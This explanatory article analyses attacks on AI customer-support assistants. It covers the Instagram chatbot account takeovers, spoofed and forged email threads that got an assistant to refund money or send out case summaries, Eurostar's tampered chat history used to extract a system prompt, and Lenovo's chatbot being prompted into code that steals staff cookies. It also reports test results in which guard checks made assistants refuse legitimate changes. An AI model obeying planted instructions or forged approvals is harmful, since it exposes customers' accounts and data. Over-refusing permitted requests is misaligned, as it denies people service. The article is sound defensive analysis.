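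Meta, however, says in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". The system should have compared the address the person supplied with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Instead, it sent a reset link to the address the person had supplied. Stone told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not at fault.

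In the published exchange, the attacker lied about owning the account but did not invent an emergency, argue with a refusal or tell the model to ignore its instructions. Willison (2026) writes that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection and faults Meta for connecting a support chatbot to a process that allowed an account takeover in one step. The attack would be prompt injection only if Meta had instructed the model to verify ownership and the attacker's message had made it ignore that instruction.

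Meta's defence depends on a narrow meaning of "tool". For the account's owner, the model and the software that acted on its request were one service, and that service gave someone else control of the account. This is true even if the model passed on the request as its designers intended and the other software should have refused it.

If attackers manipulated the model, Meta could train it further, have a second model review its tool calls, or remove its ability to start a reset. If the comparison of the two addresses was missing, Meta has to add it, which it has promised to do before relaunching the tool. The comparison is the better repair under either explanation, because code that compares two addresses gives the same result even if attackers have manipulated the model. Even a well-trained model can't detect that an address is new without receiving the old one.

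But comparing the addresses can't be the whole remedy. Meta had introduced the assistant partly to relink lost email addresses, according to the blog that Krebs on Security quotes. Someone who has lost a mailbox needs to supply a new address, which won't match the one on file. A strict comparison would block that person as well as the thief, so Meta would need some other proof of ownership, and attackers would then look for weaknesses in that.

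Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expects that Meta has blocked this tactic but that many others remain and "cannot be blocked as a class". He concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. His argument is strong if the model decides who owns an account, but if code decides, security depends on how hard the required proof is to fake.

The public record is not enough to determine how much the model contributed. Meta's letter omits the system prompt, tool descriptions and logs, which would show whether the model received the address on file, whether Meta had told it to compare addresses, and how often it refused. The letter describes a link sent by email, while the video shows a code and a button in the chat. These may be two descriptions of one process or two separate routes into an account.

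It is also unclear whether Instagram's older recovery form made the comparison. If it did, Meta left the check out when it connected the assistant, and any company that puts an assistant in front of an existing process could make the same mistake. If it did not, the weakness already existed and the assistant made it easier to find.

### When two programs read one sender differently

An assistant has even less evidence of who is writing in an email than in a chat window where the user has logged in. In August 2026 Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented his attacks on support assistants at the DEF CON 34 security conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) say in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in rewards within a few weekends. Companies therefore accepted at least some of the findings, but we cannot tell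 how common the faults are without knowing how many assistants he tested.

The simplest fault was that some assistants accepted the sender displayed on a message as genuine. Anyone can put a false name and address on an email. Mail systems have ways to detect this, but the software that looks up the customer has to receive the result.

Other assistants authenticated messages but still matched them to the wrong customer. An email can name its sender in more than one place, so the mail system may authenticate one address while the assistant uses another to find the account and a third for its reply. Each program does something reasonable by itself, but together they can accept a message as Ana's, look up Ben's account and send the answer to Ana.

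The same thing can happen with a single address. Email standards allow an address to contain parts that mail software ignores, but the database service behind the assistant may treat those parts as meaningful. De Ceukelaire found a case in which the attacker logged in as himself, and the assistant passed his address unchanged to a service that interpreted it as a request for somebody else's profile. A better model would be unlikely to prevent this, because the service misinterprets the address after the model has passed it on.

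A safer design identifies the customer once, replaces the sender's address with an internal customer number, and uses only that number from then on. It also sends replies only to the address already on file, so if Ana passes as Ben, his balance still goes to Ben. That rule protects data but doesn't prevent unauthorised actions, because a payment or a change of telephone number takes effect wherever the confirmation goes.

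An authenticated email proves only which mailbox it came from. An automatic holiday reply comes from the customer's mailbox, but it can quote the message that triggered it, and an assistant may mistake the quoted words for the customer's instructions. Before moving money or changing an account, the operator can have the customer log in to the app and confirm the request.

The operator's own accounts can also be at risk, because its support inbox receives login codes and password-reset messages from outside services it uses. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an assistant that reads and acts on everything in the inbox could pass such a code to an outsider, who could then take over the operator's account on a social network. Sending those messages to a separate mailbox that the assistant can't access would prevent this.

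### Guesses that start again on another line

Many assistants email the customer a short code and allow only a few guesses at it. De Ceukelaire got around one such limit because the assistant kept a separate count for each spelling of the email address. He got three more tries by writing the address in a different way that still led to the same account. The assistant should have counted guesses per account.

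Guesses made by phone are often counted separately from those made in the chat window, so someone who reaches the limit in chat may be able to start again by calling. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire mention taking over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which some companies use as a security question.

Four digits have only 10,000 combinations, so a stranger who gets three guesses for the whole account has a 0.03% chance of success. If the line allows three guesses per call and resets the count when the caller hangs up, someone who never repeats a guess will need about 1,670 calls on average. A person would find that tedious, but a program can make the calls. A block after three failures, such as the one on Meyer and colleagues' billing line, therefore protects an account only if it stays in place after the caller hangs up.

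Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that generating a new code for each attempt would make the extra guesses futile. That is too strong. After 1,000 different guesses at one fixed four-digit code, the chance of having hit it is 10%. If the code changes every time, it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 9.5%

Sending a new code helps mainly by alerting the customer, who will probably contact the company after finding forty unrequested codes in their inbox. Longer codes also help, since 1,000 guesses at a six-digit code succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

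Some telephone systems skip identity questions if the calling number matches the one on the account. Callers can fake the displayed number, so a match shows at most that the caller knows the number on the account. Like the location in the Instagram attacks, the number is a detail about the customer that an attacker can imitate without the customer's phone. An operator can still use a match to greet the caller in the right language or route the call, and ask for better proof before discussing the account.

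### Histories that the caller can rewrite

An assistant may identify a caller correctly at the start of a session and later rely on a false record of that session. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners examined a chatbot that answered general questions on the website of the train operator Eurostar. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes what he published in December 2025.

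At every turn, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation back to Eurostar's server. A guardrail checked the messages and signed those that passed, but the server verified only the signature on the latest one. Donald could therefore alter earlier messages in his browser and send them with a harmless new one. The model received the altered text as the true history, which let him extract its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

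Eurostar told City AM that its chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protects all customer data, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* also reports Eurostar's claim that the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts. The chatbot was close to design C. Its guardrail failed, but customers were safe because it had no customer database to reach.

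In design A the same fault could be serious. Ana could insert an earlier message in which the assistant appears to have confirmed that she is Ben, and the model could not distinguish it from a real one. The server can prevent this by keeping the history itself and accepting only the newest message from the browser. If it has to accept the history from the browser, it needs to check that every signature is valid and belongs to that conversation and that position in it. Otherwise a caller could copy a genuine confirmation from one conversation into another.

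Donald also found that the server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages. He saw a possible way for one visitor to plant content that would appear in another visitor's chat, but he did not test it, and Pen Test Partners did not try to open other people's conversations. There is therefore no evidence that the chatbot ever showed one customer's conversation to another.

A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, objects to calling most of Donald's findings vulnerabilities. The developer, who writes as mldangelo, uses that word only when somebody crosses a security boundary and causes demonstrable harm, and classes most of the findings as expected behaviour of language models or room for improvement. This classification fairly describes what Donald demonstrated. It is less helpful to an operator who plans to connect bookings to the same chatbot next year,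 because the altered history would then matter even though customers would see no change.

Donald first reported the flaws to Eurostar in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. The company had meanwhile outsourced its reporting channel and could not find his message. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publication, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fixed every issue.

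Email threads have a similar weakness, because the sender can type anything into the part that looks like a quotation of earlier messages. Some support systems display quoted text as separate messages from whoever supposedly wrote it. In an example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, the attacker wrote a false approval from the company into the quotation, and the assistant treated it as real and refunded $4,200. A human reviewer may not catch this, because the same email can contain one version for display and another in plain text. The reviewer may approve a harmless request while the model acts on a different one.

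Predictable case numbers create a more direct route to other people's sessions. If every support case has its own email address and the addresses run in sequence, an outsider can write to strangers' cases without knowing whose they are. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe using such an email to plant an instruction that makes the assistant summarise the case and send the summary out. Restricting the assistant to the current case does not prevent this, because the targeted case is the current one. The server has to reject messages from anyone who is not part of the case before the messages reach the model.

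### Replies that run on a support worker's screen

The computer maker Lenovo had an assistant named Lena, based on GPT-4. In August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that a single message of about 400 characters could make Lena write a reply containing code that a browser would run instead of display. According to *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history without removing the code.

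That code could do little harm to anyone else while it ran only in the attacker's own browser, but the attacker could then ask for a human. When a support worker opened the conversation, the code in the saved reply would run in the worker's browser and send the worker's session cookie to the attacker. A session cookie is data that a browser sends after login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone with a copy can often pass as that user without logging in.

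According to Cybernews, an attacker with a support worker's cookie could potentially have read other customers' live chats and possibly past ones, though Cybernews does not report having opened any. Lenovo acknowledged and fixed the flaw, and Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, found no evidence that criminals had used it.

Strict limits on Lena's tools would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker would have reached the customer records with a staff member's access rights, and staff have to see many customers' conversations. Eurostar's chat window also ran code in replies, but Donald demonstrated this only in his own browser. Lenovo's flaw was more serious because the reply passed from a customer's session into an employee's.

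The software behind staff screens also has to treat a model's reply as untrusted text. It can strip active code from a reply before storing it and again before displaying it. Cybernews also recommends that the website tell browsers which sources they may load content from. Browsers can hide session cookies from code running in a page. Code that slips through then can't steal those cookies, but it could still alter what the worker sees or perhaps act in the worker's name.

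### An editing permission that reached every chatbot

Access control can also fail among the people who build the assistant, before any customer writes to it. Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX service to build chatbots and telephone assistants. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in the service that let someone with permission to edit one chatbot take control of others.

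The flaw involved Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add small programs to a conversation. Within one Google Cloud project, the unit in which a company groups its resources, all chatbots that used Code Blocks ran those programs in the same environment. Varonis found that a program from one chatbot could overwrite a shared file that handled the code of all of them. The altered file could copy conversations and send them elsewhere, or insert messages that seemed to come from the chatbot, such as a request to re-enter a password.

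The attacker did not need to persuade the model, but did need permission to update the "playbook" (the written conversation flow) of at least one chatbot, and the project had to use Code Blocks. A stranger in the chat window could not carry out this attack, so The Hacker News (2026) describes the likely attacker as an insider or someone using a compromised account.

The permission check worked in the sense that it admitted only people entitled to edit a playbook, but the permission itself allowed too much. An administrator could reasonably have granted it to a contractor rewriting one chatbot's greeting, without realising that it also gave access to every conversation the other chatbots handled. Isolating the chatbots from each other, or making the shared file read-only, would have kept the permission closer to what it appeared to allow.

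Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the fix in June. A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*) that the company knew of no compromised customers, and Varonis knows of none either. This is only moderately reassuring, because Varonis found that Google's logs did not record the overwritten file and that an attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards. Varonis advises operators to check older logs for unusual changes to playbooks, which would at least show who had used the permission. The technical details come only from Varonis, since eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* found no separate advisory from Google.

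Two other flaws in the same service had more familiar causes. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) records one of them, a missing authorisation check on imported playbooks that could have let a logged-in user with certain roles take over a whole project. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and Google patched it on 15 March 2026.

The second flaw let people who had not logged in talk to chatbots that their operators had restricted, draw on those chatbots' stored knowledge and trigger the tasks they performed, according to *CVE-2025-13427* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Google has fixed the flaw in versions released after 20 August 2025. An operator that had loaded internal documents into such a chatbot, trusting the login to keep outsiders away, would unknowingly have been relying on the model to keep those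 documents private.

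## Should a chatbot handle account requests at all?

After the Instagram takeovers, Schneier concluded that chatbots were not trustworthy enough to recover accounts. A bank that agreed could limit its assistant to tasks such as explaining fees, and use trained staff or fixed forms for account recovery, payments and records of earlier sessions. Ana could then not reach Ben's money or transcripts by probing the assistant.

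Few people are as categorical as Schneier. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift calls the takeovers "a foundational architecture failure" because Meta gave the model privileged actions without privileged access controls. In the same article, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says AI itself isn't necessarily the concern, and asks whether there are adequate safeguards on what it may do. Both would presumably accept an assistant with better controls.

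In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025), the Dutch privacy regulator (AP) and competition authority (ACM) take a different line, saying that organisations with chatbots should always let people speak to an employee. Companies could still let a chatbot try first. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the ACM was seeing a "rapid increase" in complaints about chatbots, and that, according to the AP, unsatisfied customers were often passed to a second chatbot. The two regulators have since been writing joint guidelines on matters including human contact and secure data handling, and the ACM expected to finish them in autumn 2026.

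### One flaw and thousands of accounts

The best argument for restriction is that software repeats its mistakes, so anyone who writes to a chatbot can exploit the same weakness at any hour. If 500 people answer a bank's telephones instead, a story that deceives one of them may not deceive the next, and every attempt takes the caller several minutes.

The Instagram attackers took over at most about 450 accounts a day. If they had tried to match that by telephone, with ten-minute calls and a one-in-five success rate, they would have needed 2,250 calls a day, or 375 hours of talking. Software could have made the calls, but the attackers would still have had to convince a different person each time, and some of those people would have mentioned the odd requests to a supervisor.

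However, a fixed form could have given away just as many accounts if it had the same fault, which Meta says was a missing comparison between two email addresses. A form is easier to test because engineers can list its fields and try wrong values in each one, while nobody can list every sentence a caller might write. That advantage is large if a model decides who owns an account, but it nearly disappears if the chat window and the form both pass requests to the same code for the same checks.

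The case for restriction also varies with the request. Only a few honest customers, such as carers and joint account holders, need access to another person's session, so a bank can block that access with little inconvenience. Payments are more useful to automate, and the bank can cap them, ask for confirmation in its app and sometimes recover the money. Account recovery is the hardest to automate safely. The honest customer has lost the usual proof of identity, so the bank has to rely on weaker evidence, and a mistake gives someone else control of the whole account.

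### Would a person have refused?

The Next Web writes that human-run account recovery at Instagram was slow and often frustrating, but at least made people prove who they were. Human support in general is probably less reliable at checking identity than this suggests. When the threat researcher Ian Goldin compared chatbots with support staff, he assumed that callers can deceive both. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers used to target people and now target AI agents as well.

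In 2020, researchers at Princeton University reported calling five American mobile carriers and asking them to move prepaid numbers to new SIM cards. Someone who does this to a stranger's number receives the stranger's calls and login codes. All five carriers relied on identity questions that an attacker could get past, so having a person ask them gave little protection.

This doesn't show whether people or assistants are easier to deceive. A fair test would try the same lies on both, with the same records and permissions, and would also account for how many attempts an attacker can make on each. If a lie worked 5% of the time on staff and 1% of the time on an assistant, the assistant would look five times safer. But an attacker who could make 100 attempts by telephone and 1,000 by chat would expect five successes with the staff and ten with the assistant.

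Restricting chatbots also harms some customers. According to Reuters, Meta introduced the assistant because people who had lost access to their accounts had no human support. Recovering a valuable account could take weeks, according to the blog that Krebs on Security quotes. If a company moves recovery back to staff without hiring more of them, customers will wait longer, some of them while a thief uses their account.

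Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta and was a victim of the takeovers, told Reuters that it took about 5 to 10 minutes to get her account back. Her experience is unlikely to be typical, since other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. An operator that automates recovery therefore needs staff for the cases that go wrong, which is close to what the Dutch regulators ask for.

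A common compromise is to let the assistant prepare an answer or a refund and have an employee approve it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire warn that an attacker who controls what the employee sees can also get the approval, for example if the screen presents an outsider's comment as company policy. Approval is a stronger safeguard when the screen also shows facts taken directly from the bank's systems, such as the address on file and the date of the last change. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary may have nothing on the screen to check it against.

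### What protection costs honest customers

The easiest protection to add is an instruction not to reveal confidential information. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such an instruction in *CRMArena-Pro*. They work at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records, and they filled two test copies of it with invented data. The assistant could search the records by writing its own queries, as in design A.

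For each simulated company, the researchers wrote 240 requests that the assistant should refuse. A third asked for other customers' details, such as telephone numbers and orders. The rest asked for internal figures or for company knowledge such as unpublished pricing. The researchers tested the assistant first with its normal instructions and then with added guidelines to decline requests for sensitive information. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was a refusal. They also measured how well the assistant did two ordinary tasks, answering questions from help articles and working out which item a customer meant.

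The table gives the results for multi-turn conversations at the business-to-business company. Each cell gives the figure without the added guidelines, then with them.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Confidential requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 12.8% → 13.5% | 0.4% → 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.2% → 16.4% | 0.4% → 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.7% → 11.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% → 22.7% | 0.8% → 21.3% |
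| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% → 18.3% | 2.9% → 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1% → 15.1% | 0.4% → 23.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% → 28.1% | 0.4% → 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.2% → 17.9% | 0.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.3% → 15.4% | 0.0% → 2.9% |

The models refused almost no requests without the guidelines, and even the most cautious model refused fewer than half when given them. An assistant that tried to answer and found nothing also counted as failing to refuse, so these figures don't measure how often data leaked.

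Huang and colleagues conclude that models complete fewer ordinary tasks when given confidentiality guidelines. The average completion rate fell from 20.1% to 17.6%, but two models completed more tasks with the guidelines than without. In single-turn conversations, the average fell by less than one percentage point. Each score is based on about 200 ordinary requests, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. All nine models are old, and newer ones are better at both protecting confidential information and completing ordinary tasks.

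Much of this trade-off comes from letting the model search every customer's records. In design B, the tool would never return another customer's telephone number, so the assistant would not need to be stricter with callers to keep that number private. It would still have to judge whether to reveal internal figures in the caller's own file.

Checks on tool calls can also block legitimate requests. In 2026 tests, Kang and colleagues added ToolGuard, the policy code that can't read the conversation, to an airline assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of forbidden requests the assistant refused in all four runs rose from 23 to 24 out of 24, but the number of legitimate changes it completed in all four fell from 13 to 5 out of 26. PolicyGuard caused no such drop.

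How the operator writes the rules also matters. With GPT 5.4 and only an automatically generated checklist, PolicyGuard blocked 60.1% of the calls it checked, and 28.8% of the runs that required a change succeeded. When the verifier also received the full policy, PolicyGuard blocked 44.1% of the calls and the success rate rose to 44.2%. It caught forbidden requests equally well in both cases, so the extra blocks only made the service worse.

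Even a small rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, because most callers are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 recovery requests are fraudulent, and that an added identity check stops 95% of the fraudulent requests and 3% of the honest ones. The check would then stop 95 fraudulent requests and 2,997 honest ones. If staff spend 20 minutes on each, that adds about a thousand hours of work. This may be worthwhile when a fraud could empty a savings account, but not when it could only change a delivery date. A bank can therefore ask for stronger proof only before risky actions, such as a payment soon after a change of address, and not for balance enquiries.

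### Counting both kinds of failure

An assistant that refuses every request never leaks anything, so a single score can be misleading. In the airline test, such an assistant would score 48%, if refusing were enough to pass each task that called for a refusal, while GPT 5.4 scored 46% without PolicyGuard.

A company can measure the two sides separately before release. It sets up a copy of the complete system, with the same tools and permissions, and fills it with invented customers whose accounts contain planted facts. Two groups of callers then use it. Ordinary callers ask for things they are entitled to, and some of their requests should resemble attacks, such as a joint account holder asking about a payment her husband made. Adversarial callers try to get other people's records or make the chatbot take forbidden actions. The testers compare each transcript with the tool logs and the final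 state of the database, and keep four counts.

| Count | What the testers look for | Conversations to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | A planted fact that the caller had no right to know | Those in which a caller sought such a fact |
| Fabrications | A statement about a record or an action that matches nothing in the logs | All |
| Wrong actions | A change to the database that the rules forbid or the caller didn't want | Those in which the assistant could make changes |
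| Wrongful refusals | A permitted request that the assistant turned down | Those with a permitted request |

The software can also disclose another caller's information during an ordinary call if it attaches the wrong history. So testers should search every transcript for planted facts and report disclosures in ordinary calls separately.

The forbidden requests have to be realistic. Nakash and colleagues found theirs by running an assistant without any policy on 50 ordinary airline tasks and comparing its actions with the correct ones. Where they differed, the assistant had often done something the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The researchers inspected each difference by hand and kept 20 of the tasks. A company can do the same with its own rules and past requests, which is quicker than inventing attacks and stays closer to what customers ask for.

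In several tasks of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer asks an ordinary question and a confidential field, such as the company's internal discount guidance, sits next to the answer. The assistant passes if it answers the question and leaves out the field. It fails if it reveals the value or claims that no such value exists. In one task the company has decided to share a risk score with customers, so an assistant that withholds it fails. Without a task like this, testers could mistake an assistant that habitually withholds information for one that understands the rules.

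The same benchmark plants false documents among the company's files. One states that a customer's open tickets are on hold and don't count, and a model that relies on it reports no open tickets when the records show three. This error leaks no data and changes no records, so only comparing the answer with the records reveals it. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a caller who demands a customer's "full package" in a regulator's name, and the assistant has to provide what is shareable and withhold the protected fields. Handing over everything and refusing everything are both wrong, but neither changes the database, so the test has to check the text of the reply.

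### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose the adversarial callers hold 300 conversations and no planted fact gets out. If the true probability of a leak is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a leak rate above 1% would have produced at least one leak in 95% of such tests. For n clean trials in general, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

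p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If one leak occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n, or 1.6% for 300 conversations.

A 1% upper limit on the leak rate is weak assurance for a large operator, because it allows up to 10,000 leaks in a million conversations like those in the test. Most real callers are honest, and if only one in a thousand is an attacker, the same limit allows up to ten leaks in a million conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million test conversations without a leak, which is far more than most companies would pay for.

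The conversations may also not be independent. If the 300 are 30 requests repeated ten times each, and an assistant that resists a request once nearly always resists it again, the company has learned about as much as it would from 30 independent trials. The limit is then close to 10%.

The limit also applies only to callers like those in the test. In Nakash and colleagues' shop, the assistant had to verify customers before acting. With GPT-4o as the assistant, callers without a strategy never got past this rule in 120 conversations, which suggests a rate below 2.5% by the rule of three. When GPT-4o planned the attacks with CRAFT, 3 of 120 succeeded. When Qwen2.5-70B replaced it as the attacker, 11 succeeded, or 9.2%. A company that had tested only with the first group would have underestimated the risk from the other two. Companies should test with several attacking models, and with people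 as well, since human attackers have broken defences that automated ones did not.

Ownership checks in code need a different kind of test. An engineer can log in as Ana, call each tool directly with Ben's account number and see whether it returns any of his data. The model isn't involved, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate how often a check fails, and a single call that returns Ben's data proves a fault. Fifteen tools need a few dozen such tests, which the company can rerun whenever it changes the code. Test conversations can then focus on what only the model controls, such as what it promises, what it makes up and what it mentions from Ana's own file.

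### When a customer's record gets out

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what happens next. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, describes it more simply as unauthorised or unintended access to personal data. Reading Ben's transactions to Ana is a breach even if she asked an innocent question and the software attached the wrong history. A changed address on Ben's account can also be a breach.

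Article 33 requires the bank to notify its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The bank may skip this notification only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to Ben is high, Article 34 normally requires the bank to tell him too, in clear and plain language. The bank must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report. If another company runs the assistant on the bank's behalf, that company must tell the bank about a breach without undue delay.

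The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, defines this as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first, so a screenshot appearing online does not necessarily start the 72 hours. If the bank can prove from its tool logs that none of Ben's data entered Ana's session, it has a fabrication to fix but no disclosure to report. An invented story about a real, named customer may still conflict with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A bank that kept no logs can't rule out a disclosure and may have to report one that never happened.

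Article 32 also requires security that suits the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work. It sets no number of clean conversations.

The law protects customers from wrongful refusals too. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a legal commentary, explains that the GDPR gives people a right to human review of decisions that software alone makes about them, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. EU rules on consumer credit and on financial services sold at a distance add a right to human intervention when customers deal with a chatbot. A refused discount would rarely qualify for review under the GDPR, but a refused loan probably would. A bank can therefore let an assistant give the first answer to a loan request, as long as an employee has the authority to change that answer.
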